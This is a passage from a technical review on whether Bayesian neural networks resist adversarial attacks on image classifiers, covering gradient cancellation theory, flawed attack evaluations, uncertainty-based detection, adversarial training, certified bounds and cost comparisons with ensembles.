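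Carbone and colleagues looked for this effect in BNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They sampled one set of networks with HMC, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and another with variational inference. For 1,000 test images, they computed the gradient at every pixel, averaged over the sampled networks. Single networks had clearly non-zero gradients, but the averages shrank as the number of samples grew, and by about 100 samples nearly all were close to zero. The HMC gradients shrank faster, which fits the theorem, since HMC approximates the true posterior more closely.

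Bortolussi and colleagues added a test in which they knew the manifold exactly. The inputs were points on a straight line in a plane, and the task was to predict a smooth function of position. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for BNNs sampled with HMC, depending on the assumed label noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The cancellation therefore occurs in networks of finite width, at least when the data are this simple.

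However, a shrinking gradient is weak evidence of safety. The formula above shows that averaging shrinks any collection of varying gradients, whether or not their mean is zero. Suppose μ is 0.02 instead of 0. The typical gradient still falls from 0.60 to 0.063 over the first 100 samples, almost as it would if μ were 0. But the remaining 0.02 is enough for an attack, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient and an image has many pixels. If an attacker moves each of 784 pixels by 0.1 in the right direction, the loss rises by roughly 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1.6, which would cut the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.19. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that tiny gradients with a meaningful sign could still produce effective attacks.

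Even a zero gradient describes the loss only at the original image. Suppose that moving off the manifold in either direction also lowers both logits in the example by 8u². Every slope at u = 0 stays the same, but at u = 0.6 the two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.89 and 0.02. These average to 0.46, so the prediction becomes "dog". An attack that starts at u = 0 has no slope to follow, but one that starts a small random distance away does. The dead pixels of the previous section behave similarly, because their random weights cancel in the average slope but not in the hidden units' average output.

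The ideal case can be safer than the theorem alone implies. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the average output at distance u from a flat manifold is its value on the manifold multiplied by $e^{-u^2/2\ell^2}$, where ℓ is a constant that sets how quickly the function varies. The output shrinks but never changes sign, so in a two-class problem the predicted label stays the same however far the input moves perpendicular to the manifold. Experiments are needed to show whether trained image classifiers are close to this case.

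### The first robustness tests

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging gradients over 250 posterior samples. As a control, they also moved every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction. The table shows percent accuracy after each attack.

| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
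| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

They took the success of the random attack as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. That success also casts doubt on the other columns. An attacker can use the random images too, so the HMC network's true robust accuracy on MNIST can't be much above 85 percent. The 97 percent figure reflects the weakness of PGD in this experiment, since it missed damaging alterations that random signs found.

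A comparison with deep ensembles seemed to show that the Bayesian posterior was essential for robustness. Under PGD attack on 1,000 MNIST images, a variational BNN had 89.8 percent accuracy, compared with 1.45 percent for an ordinary network and 0.3 percent for an ensemble of 100 networks. Carbone and colleagues concluded that averaging networks trained from different random starts is not enough to make them robust. According to their theory, this is because only a suitable posterior gives mirror-image networks equal weight.

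Bortolussi and colleagues later reported lower figures for networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 50 samples for the gradients. Under PGD with the same size limit on MNIST, accuracy was 86.4 percent for HMC, 50.8 percent for variational inference and 33.4 percent for an ordinary network. But the HMC network's clean accuracy was 91.4 percent, seven points below the ordinary network's. They also trained more than 1,000 BNNs and found that the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, whereas variational networks tended to show the opposite relation.

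Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, varied the number of sampled networks. They sampled the networks with SGLD, a stochastic-gradient sampler, and attacked them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM and 40-step PGD. The averages were much more robust than an ordinary network, and averaging more networks increased robustness. A single student network trained to imitate the average was only marginally more robust than an ordinary one.

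Vadera and colleagues concluded that the student had failed to learn how the average behaves away from the training data. Another possible explanation is that their attack on the average was weaker than their attack on the student. To save memory, they added up the gradients of the separate networks' losses and treated the sum as the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The two differ for a logarithmic loss, and using the sum usually makes the attack weaker. The student is a single network, so the attack on it did not have this problem. Part of the apparent benefit of averaging more networks may therefore come from the weaker attack.

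Attacks that don't use gradients gave an early sign that BNNs are less robust than gradient-based attacks suggest. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random perturbations within the size limit, queries the BNN with each one, keeps those that produce higher loss, then combines and mutates them to make the next generation. On MNIST, PGD left the HMC networks with about 95 percent accuracy. The genetic algorithm was up to 40 percent more effective there and up to 30 percent more effective on Fashion-MNIST.

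An attack without access to the weights should not beat one that has it, unless the gradients are misleading. Yuan and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps, so part of the difference may come from a weak attack. They still judged the HMC networks considerably more robust than ordinary ones. Bortolussi and colleagues also reported that BNNs resisted a gradient-free attack called ZOO. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, so it can fail for the same reasons as PGD. Yuan and colleagues found that the two performed about equally against HMC.

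### Errors in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found mistakes in the attacks, including three in the code of Carbone and colleagues.

The first was to average gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction. Let $p_s$ be the probability that network s gives to the correct label, $\mathcal L_s = -\ln p_s$ its loss, and $\bar p$ the average of the probabilities. The faulty attack follows the first of these gradients and the expected-prediction attack follows the second:

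$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \nabla \mathcal L_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla(-\ln \bar p) = \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla \mathcal L_s$$

The faulty attack maximizes the mean of the networks' losses, while the correct attack maximizes the loss of their averaged prediction. The correct attack gives little weight to networks it has already fooled. The faulty attack gives them full weight, and because a logarithmic loss has no upper limit, it can keep raising the loss of one fooled network without changing the BNN's answer. Suppose an attacker can make three networks give the correct label, "cat", probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, or of 0.4 each. The faulty attack chooses the first option because its mean loss is higher (2.37 against 0.92), but the averaged prediction is still "cat", at 0.60. The correct attack chooses the second option because the loss of its averaged prediction is higher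 (0.92 against 0.51), and the attack succeeds.

The second mistake was to apply the softmax twice. Standard attack software is designed to take logits and apply a softmax to them, but a BNN already outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into at most 0.10. Very different predictions become almost alike, which weakens the attack.

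The third was numerical. The sampled networks had very large logits, and for a large fraction of samples the computed gradients were exactly zero. If the correct logit exceeds the others by g, the loss gradient contains a factor of roughly $e^{-g}$. When g is 110, this factor is too small for the usual 32-bit format to represent, so it is rounded to zero. Such a gradient vanishes because the network is extremely confident, not because gradients cancel across the posterior. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while constructing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original BNN.

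The earlier ensemble result suggests that averaging gradients was not the most damaging of these mistakes. If Carbone and colleagues attacked their 100-network ensemble with the same procedure, the attack averaged gradients there too, and it still reduced accuracy to 0.3 percent. The overflow could explain why only the BNN appeared to resist, but it can't explain all the evidence, because many single sampled networks had clearly non-zero gradients.

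With the corrections in place, Feng and colleagues obtained these percent accuracies on MNIST:

| Method | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9 | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The fall from 97.0 to 2.19 percent exaggerates the effect of the mistakes. Carbone and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.1 and ran PGD for 15 steps, whereas the corrected test allowed changes of up to 0.3 and ran 40 steps. Tripling the limit would let an attacker do more damage to any classifier, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall comes from the corrections.

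Feng and colleagues re-evaluated a different defence, a 2021 training method by Zhang and colleagues, while keeping the perturbation limit fixed. Zhang and colleagues' code attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average and used a PGD step far larger than the limit itself. At a limit of 0.3, correcting the evaluation lowered accuracy from 25.3 to 8.6 percent under FGSM and from 3.6 to 0.04 percent under PGD. The mistakes clearly matter, but this BNN had little robustness to PGD even before the correction.

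The lower figures in Bortolussi and colleagues' later paper remain untested. They come from different networks, and the paper's formula for the attack still averages the gradients of the separate losses. Feng and colleagues didn't re-run Vadera and colleagues' experiment either, because they examined only work with public code.

### New tests with corrected attacks

The stronger evidence against Bayesian robustness comes from networks that Feng and colleagues trained themselves. They attacked the averaged prediction, using ten posterior samples for each attack step and 100 for the network's predictions. They tested HMC, dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights directly. They limited the size of perturbations to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255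 for CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy for a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.57 | 6.7 | – |
| Dropout | 10.2 | 0.52 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 0.64 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
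| Deterministic network | 37.2 | 1.10 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

Under PGD, every method's accuracy is below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The BNNs do no better than the deterministic network, even though they use 100 forward passes per prediction instead of one. Results from a weak attack can be misleading. In the FGSM column, function-space inference keeps 42 percent accuracy under the single-step attack, but 40 steps of PGD reduce it to less than 1 percent.

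Because these size limits could be large enough to hide a moderate advantage, Feng and colleagues repeated the tests over a range of smaller limits. Accuracy at those limits varied a great deal with the random seed and the training settings, but they found no marked advantage for BNNs. An earlier study, Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford thesis, compared an HMC-sampled BNN with a deterministic network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

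A more serious limitation of the HMC results is that the convolutional network has only about 100,000 weights and the chains were short, with 100 samples discarded and 100 kept. A defender of the theorem could argue that the network was too narrow and the chains too short to approach the ideal posterior. Feng and colleagues accept that the robustness of larger HMC-sampled networks is an open question. This defence would have little practical value, however, because the BNNs that are feasible to use are further from the exact posterior than these.

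### Attacks on the uncertainty score

A BNN that misclassifies an attacked image might still be useful if it signalled that something was wrong. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that disagreement between dropout samples could reveal attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several mistakes in their code as well. One mistake was clipping pixel values from a 0 to 255 scale to between 0 and 1, which made all the noisy comparison images nearly identical. With the mistakes corrected, detection was no better than chance.

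They then tested detection in their own BNNs on sets that were half clean and half attacked images. The BNN rejects the images with the highest predictive entropy, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent. Random rejection scores 50. Feng and colleagues give the lowest and highest possible scores as 12.5 and 87.5, treating the accuracy curve as a straight line. For a classifier that gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, the exact limits are 15.3 and 84.7.

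They used ordinary PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps of PGD+ push the prediction away from the BNN's original prediction, and the next 40 lower the predictive entropy while keeping the perturbation within the same size limit.

In another test, half the images came from the training distribution and half from an unfamiliar dataset (Fashion-MNIST for networks trained on MNIST, and MNIST for those trained on Fashion-MNIST). The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, using PGD to lower the networks' predictive entropy on them.

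| Dataset and method | Attacked images: PGD | Attacked images: PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, unaltered | Unfamiliar images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
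| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |

On MNIST, all four methods detect unaltered pictures of clothing almost perfectly. After the attack, the three approximate methods score close to the minimum, so they reject genuine digits and accept the clothing. HMC's score drops much less but is still slightly worse than that of random rejection. In detecting attacked digits, HMC on MNIST is the only combination of method and dataset that still scores above 50. Every method used 100 samples per prediction, so HMC's advantage comes from a better posterior rather than more samples.

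Ordinary PGD defeats most of the detectors even though it does not target entropy. A strong attack on the label often leaves the BNN more confident in the wrong class than it is about many clean images. Predictive entropy can flag inputs that happen to be unfamiliar, as in the previous section, but an attacker who knows the model can deliberately lower it. Extra samples at prediction time would then only estimate the lowered entropy more precisely.

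### Where the theorem still applies

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but they object that it does not seem to explain the reported experiments, because infinite width is impossible, the tested networks misclassified between 1 and 17 percent of clean images, and their posteriors were approximate. Carbone and colleagues had acknowledged that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a trained BNN is to the ideal limit. Bortolussi and colleagues published the later theorem in a journal in 2025 with the same main restrictions: it assumes infinite width and guarantees robustness only against gradient-based attacks.

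Later researchers have started from the premise that BNNs are vulnerable. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) cite Feng and colleagues for the view that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, but describe the subject as still under debate. They design attacks that can steer a BNN's whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty, towards one the attacker has chosen. These attacks need only the ability to draw samples from the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs on attacked images as a defence and includes PGD+ among its tests. All its BNNs use variational inference, so it adds no evidence about HMC.

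To check whether gradients that shrink as S grows mean the BNN is safe or the attack has failed, Feng and colleagues recommend raising the size limit until the model breaks. With pixels between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If the BNN's accuracy under PGD is still high at that limit, the attack has failed. They then suggest attacking a deterministic network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed samples. They used a version of this against Smith and Gal's model, first attacking the network with dropout switched off, then altering the resulting images further to lower the BNN's entropy. The final images reduced the BNN's accuracy to 2 percent and fooled its detector.

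## How sample counts at prediction and in the attack affect robust accuracy

Feng and colleagues kept the sample counts fixed in their new tests, so their results don't show how robust accuracy depends on them. The defender chooses how many samples to use for prediction and the attacker chooses how many to use in the attack, so the two counts need separate experiments.

### A moving target

A BNN that draws fresh samples for every prediction is harder to attack, because the attacker computes the altered image on one set of sampled networks and the BNN classifies it with another. BNNs that use variational inference or dropout usually work this way. A BNN that stores its HMC samples normally reuses them, so an attacker who has a copy can target the exact networks that will make the prediction.

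Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when an attack on one set of samples fails against another. Let m be the margin, which is the averaged probability of the correct class minus that of a rival class. Let g be the direction in image space that lowers the margin fastest, with a length equal to the rate of decrease. If the attacker adds an alteration δ at an angle α to g, and the margin is roughly linear near the image, then

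$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) - \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha$$

The attack fails if the margin stays positive against every rival class. A large margin, a short gradient and a wide angle between the gradient and the alteration all help the defender. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the gradient g has length 0.4 and the alteration has length 1.5. An alteration along g lowers the margin by 0.6, so the attack succeeds. At 45 degrees to g, the alteration lowers the margin by only 0.42, and the attack fails.

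Real networks are nonlinear, so Däubener and Fischer also derived a condition that allows for limited curvature. They checked both conditions on 100 Fashion-MNIST images. The linear condition predicted the BNN's accuracy well for small alterations. The condition that allows for curvature is a true guarantee, but it covered almost no images for larger alterations.

### Why more prediction samples leave the attack about as strong

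More prediction samples bring g closer to its average over the posterior, which narrows the angle between g and a well-aimed attack. This alone would help the attacker. But averaging also cancels some of the variation between the networks' gradients, which makes g shorter and helps the defender.

The two effects cancel exactly on average. Write u for the attack direction, scaled to length 1, and μ for the mean gradient over the posterior. The product ‖g‖ cos α is the dot product g · u. Because the BNN draws its prediction samples independently of the attack,

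$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[g]\cdot\mathbb{E}[u] = \mu\cdot\mathbb{E}[u]$$

The average of S gradients has the same mean for every S, so the number of prediction samples drops out.

Suppose μ has length 1 and the individual networks' gradients scatter around it at a typical distance of 3. With hundreds of pixels, the scatter in one set of samples is nearly perpendicular to the scatter in another. Against an attack that averages 100 samples, the approximate values are:

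| Prediction samples | Length of g | cos α | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.162 | 0.303 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.378 | 0.695 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.044 | 0.917 | 0.96 |

The sample count does matter if the BNN reuses a fixed set of samples that the attacker knows. The attacker can then follow g exactly, so cos α is 1 and the product equals the length of g. As the previous section showed, g shrinks as samples are added. Its length falls from 3.16 with one sample to 1.04 with 100, and levels off at the length of μ. Fresh draws therefore help a BNN that averages very few samples, but hardly matter for one that averages 100.

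Robust accuracy can change even when the average effect is constant, because it depends on how often the margin falls below zero. Suppose the margin after an attack averages 0.1 over the posterior, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between networks. If the margins are roughly normal, one sample gives the correct label 63 percent of the time, and 100 samples almost always do. For an image with an average margin of −0.1, one sample is right 37 percent of the time, and 100 samples almost never are. Extra samples make the outcome for each image more predictable, but they change robust accuracy only if one kind of image is more common than the other.

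### The experiment with 1 to 100 prediction samples

Däubener and Fischer tested this on Fashion-MNIST using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, including an infinite mixture and a BNN with a variational posterior. They trained the infinite mixture directly to make the averaged prediction fit the labels, so its weight distribution isn't an approximate posterior. For CIFAR-10, they used wide residual networks with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6.

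They attacked each network with a single gradient step, averaging over 100 samples. They limited the total length of the alteration (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones:

| Prediction samples | Variational BNN | Infinite mixture | Dropout 0.3 | Dropout 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
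| 1 | 83.0 / 35.8 | 79.2 / 44.7 | 92.1 / 42.6 | 92.7 / 47.2 |
| 5 | 84.8 / 36.2 | 84.3 / 47.1 | 92.6 / 42.7 | 93.5 / 47.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 / 36.3 | 85.0 / 47.2 | 92.7 / 42.7 | 93.6 / 47.0 |
| 100 | 85.2 / 36.5 | 85.7 / 48.0 | 92.7 / 42.8 | 93.7 / 47.0 |

For the variational BNN, 99 extra passes raise robust accuracy by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.9 between repeated single-sample tests. The dropout networks don't change measurably. Only the infinite mixture gains noticeably, by 3.3 points, and most of that comes from the first five samples.

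Even that gain seems to come from better accuracy in general. Robust accuracy was 56 percent of clean accuracy for the infinite mixture and 43 percent for the variational BNN, whether they used one sample or 100. The extra samples corrected some predictions on clean images, and about the usual share of those predictions stayed correct under attack.

The differences between columns are much larger than those between rows. The probability of the correct class varies more across the infinite mixture's sampled networks than across the BNN's (standard deviation 0.047 versus 0.019), and the infinite mixture keeps 11.5 points more accuracy under attack with 100 samples. The network with the higher dropout rate has a similar but smaller advantage over the one with the lower rate. Däubener and Fischer attribute this to the wider angles that varied gradients produce.

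However, part of the infinite mixture's advantage may be an artefact. Its predictions were often so confident that the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanished. Computing the attack from the logits instead lowered the mixture's accuracy further but did not make the attack on the BNN more successful.

### More samples for the attack

Extra samples help the attacker because they bring u closer to the direction of μ. In the example above, the margin falls by an average of 0.32 per unit of alteration when the attacker uses one sample, 0.73 with ten and 0.96 with 100. This average can't exceed 1, the length of μ, so here too the returns diminish.

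Däubener and Fischer found this pattern in every model they tested. Their clearest figures come from a large CIFAR-100 network that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks. They added a Laplace approximation to its last layer and varied the number of attack samples:

| Attack samples | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average cos α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 0.255 |
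| 10 | 43.9 | 0.268 |

A defender who tested this network with one attack sample would overestimate its robust accuracy by at least four points. How many attack samples are enough depends on the model. Increasing the attack samples from 100 to 1,000 hardly lowered the variational BNN's accuracy, while about five were enough for the network with a dropout rate of 0.3.

Däubener and Fischer argue that fresh draws give the defender an advantage that no number of attack samples can remove, because the angle never reaches zero. Their derivation suggests that this advantage is small. With unlimited attack samples, u points along μ and the margin falls on average by ‖μ‖‖δ‖. The same one-step attack would reduce the margin by the same amount against the exact posterior average, which has no randomness. A longer gradient offsets the effect of the remaining angle.

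The attacker can also use less computation. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed attacks on the single network at the posterior mean and used them against BNNs that averaged 50 samples. A one-step attack on the mean network matched a one-step attack averaging five samples on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, it took 88 milliseconds per batch of images instead of 366. PGD on the mean network worked less well because the alterations became too specific to that network. PGD with at least two fresh samples per step was usually the strongest attack.

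The computational burden therefore favours the attacker, who needs extra samples only while preparing an image, whereas the defender needs them for every prediction, including those on harmless images. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) were similarly sceptical of defences that randomly transform the input before classifying it. They found that most such defences contain too little randomness and are weaker than people had thought.

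Däubener and Fischer's main tests don't establish that any of these networks is robust, because they used one-step attacks, which are weak. In Feng and colleagues' tests, ordinary BNNs lost almost all their accuracy to PGD. Däubener and Fischer also ran 100-step PGD in an appendix, and accuracy fell below the one-step results. More attack samples still made the attack stronger, but they didn't repeat the experiment on prediction samples with PGD. The claim that the number of prediction samples, S, matters under a strong attack is therefore a plausible extrapolation from theory and one-step tests.

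### BNNs trained on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an ordinary network robust. Each training step attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Feng and colleagues note that, after nearly a decade of proposed defences, only adversarial training has produced robustness that holds up at the usual attack strengths.

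Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined this method with variational inference. Ordinary variational training looks for a weight distribution $q$ that fits the clean images while staying close to the prior. Adv-BNN fits the worst nearby version of each image instead:

$$\max_q\;\sum_i \min_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\bigr] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior})$$

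Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary BNN was no more robust than an undefended network, but that Adv-BNN did much better than adversarial training alone. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.035 on CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN kept 45.4 percent accuracy, against 31.1 percent for a single adversarially trained network. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, 10 to 20 forward passes were enough, and the number did not seem to depend on the strength of the attack.

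Their attack drew one new set of weights at each PGD step. One sample gives a noisy gradient, so many steps may partly undo one another. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several samples at every step and re-tested the published model on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, using 40 samples per prediction. Zimmermann also tuned the adversarial training of the single network more carefully. The percent accuracies were:

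| Model | Clean | Limit 0.035 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, as Liu and colleagues reported it | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Single network, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN, original attack | 59.9 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN retrained on the stronger attack | 53.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The weak attack and the poorly tuned comparison network account for all of Adv-BNN's reported lead on STL-10. At the smaller limit, the attack contributed 7.3 points to the reported 10.2-point lead and the comparison network 3.2, which leaves Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At the larger limit, correcting for both turns a 14.1-point lead into a 2.2-point deficit. Retraining Adv-BNN on the stronger attack put it ahead again, by 0.6 points at the smaller limit and 2.6 at the larger, but Zimmermann cautions that the choice of training settings could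 explain differences this small.

Even this result may overstate the BNN's robustness, because Zimmermann averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of using the stronger expected-prediction attack. However, Zimmermann re-tested only STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems. The 14-point lead on CIFAR-10 has therefore not been checked in the same way, although Liu and colleagues obtained it with the same kind of attack.

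A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attack as random and trains a BNN on images drawn from a distribution of possible attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one certain attack and one setting of the weights. The framework's MNIST tests use the same convolutional design with variational inference throughout. Under 50-step PGD with a total alteration of length 2, the results were:

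| Training of the BNN | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96 | 6 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87 | 14 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 67 |
| Mixture of several noisy attacks and clean images with noise | 97 | 70 |

The first BNN had 6 percent accuracy despite averaging over a posterior, and changing the training images raised this by 64 points. In Zimmermann's tests, replacing a single adversarially trained network with an adversarially trained BNN changed accuracy by between −2.2 and 2.6 points. The datasets and attacks differ, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable, but adversarial training clearly accounts for most of the robustness. The second row uses a weak version of adversarial training, with one-step attacks instead of PGD, so we can't infer much from its poor result about the standard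 method.

The framework also includes a defence that works at prediction time by averaging predictions over the clean images an attacker might have started from. It kept 81 percent accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy to 89 percent. With only five posterior samples and 100 candidate images, it took 2,470 milliseconds per image instead of 1.6, whereas robust training adds nothing to prediction time.

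Training takes longer when the attack uses more samples. Däubener, Frank and colleagues trained BNNs on attacked images in about 30 percent of batches. On MNIST, training took 134 seconds when they attacked the posterior-mean network, 592 seconds with PGD and five samples per step, and 1,067 seconds with ten. Of the methods they compared, only these two PGD versions consistently produced more robust BNNs than attacking the posterior-mean network. The extra training is needed only once, so it may be a better use of computation than drawing extra samples at every prediction.

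### Guarantees that hold against every attack

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, obtained a guaranteed lower limit by training BNNs for which they could prove that no input change up to a given size alters the label.

Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.7. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the unit's value must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Passing such ranges through every layer gives a lower bound on the probability of the correct class and an upper bound on that of each rival. For a BNN, we average these bounds over the sampled networks. If the correct class's average lower bound is above every rival's average upper bound, no attack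 within the pixel limit can succeed against those samples.

Wicker and colleagues also used the lower bound during training. Their best BNNs had a certified accuracy of about 75 percent on MNIST and 73 percent on Fashion-MNIST, for pixel changes of up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they reached about 50 percent, but only for changes of up to 1/255, an eighth of the limit that Feng and colleagues used. Wicker and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best results for single networks, so it isn't evidence that the posterior adds robustness.

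On MNIST, the BNNs that Wicker and colleagues trained on PGD attacks kept about 80 percent accuracy under PGD but had a certified accuracy of zero. That score does not prove the networks are vulnerable, because the ranges used for certification are often wider than the values a real image can produce. The HMC network with ordinary training also resisted PGD but had a certified accuracy of zero, and Wicker and colleagues warned that a different attack might defeat it. Feng and colleagues later defeated similar networks.

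The guarantee covers only the samples already checked. If the BNN draws fresh samples for each prediction, the guarantee holds only with some probability, which depends on the sample counts. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, the bound measured on 100 samples has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding its true posterior average by 0.15. With 1,000 samples, that margin falls to 0.05. The fresh samples also vary, which adds more uncertainty. A defender can instead get an exact guarantee by fixing the samples in advance. This gives up the unpredictability of fresh samples, which offered little protection anyway.

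### Whether adversarial training is still Bayesian

Feng and colleagues regard adversarially trained BNNs as a departure from standard Bayesian inference, and consider it unclear whether anything besides the adversarial training makes these networks robust. Adversarial training replaces the observed images in the likelihood with altered ones that depend on the weights, so the result may not be a posterior.

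Wicker and colleagues answer that their method only changes the likelihood. For each label, they take the lowest probability that a network gives to that label on any image the attacker could produce, and average it with the probability on the clean image. They call the result a well-defined probability, but the values for all the labels can sum to less than 1. Suppose a network's probability for "cat" ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across the attacker's possible images, and the only other class is "dog". The lowest value is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", which sum to 0.7. The clean probabilities sum to 1, so the averages still sum to less than 1. The result is therefore better understood as a penalty on fragile weights than as a likelihood.

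The unified framework avoids this difficulty in theory by averaging over random attacks that do not depend on the label, but the attacks in its experiments do use the label, as most effective attacks must. The same paper proves that an earlier method, Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), has no valid posterior. That method alternates between drawing weights that lower the loss and drawing altered data that raise it, and no joint distribution is consistent with both steps.

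Generalized Bayesian inference can accommodate these methods because it replaces the likelihood with the exponential of minus a chosen loss, which may include an attack. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) defines adversarially robust posteriors this way and proves bounds on their error on new data. The robust posterior consistently improved robustness in experiments, but the analysis mainly covers linear regression, which is far simpler than a neural network.

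When the training objective penalizes vulnerability to attacks, disagreement between the sampled networks no longer reflects only the uncertainty left by the data. The unified framework's MNIST results suggest that this can affect the model's uncertainty estimates even without an attack. The BNN trained on a mixture of attacks was as accurate on clean images as the ordinary BNN, but its NLL was higher (0.22 versus 0.12).

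## Comparison with deep ensembles and single networks at equal cost

An engineer with enough compute for ten forward passes per input could use it for ten posterior samples, ten separately trained networks, one much larger network, or one ordinary network run on ten altered copies of the input. Which of these predicts best depends on the network, the metric and the resources the engineer counts.

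### What to hold fixed

Fixing the number of forward passes is the natural rule for a service that classifies millions of images. On a phone, memory may matter more, and in a car the limit may be the time until the answer arrives. Where training makes up much of the cost, the fair measure is total computation:

$$C = C_{\text{train}} + N \cdot S \cdot c$$

where N is the number of predictions, S the number of passes for each, and c the cost of one pass.

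Results from Ashukha and colleagues show how much the rule matters. The next table gives the NLL on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling for several ways of building on or replacing a VGG16, an older 16-layer network. Costs are approximate multiples of the cost of one VGG16.

| Model | Computation per prediction | Stored weights | Training | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VGG16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.223 |
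| Ten variational samples | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.184 |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.184 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.148 |
| One ResNet-110 | under 1 | 0.1 | under 1 | 0.150 |
| One WideResNet | 17 | 2.4 | 13 | 0.125 |

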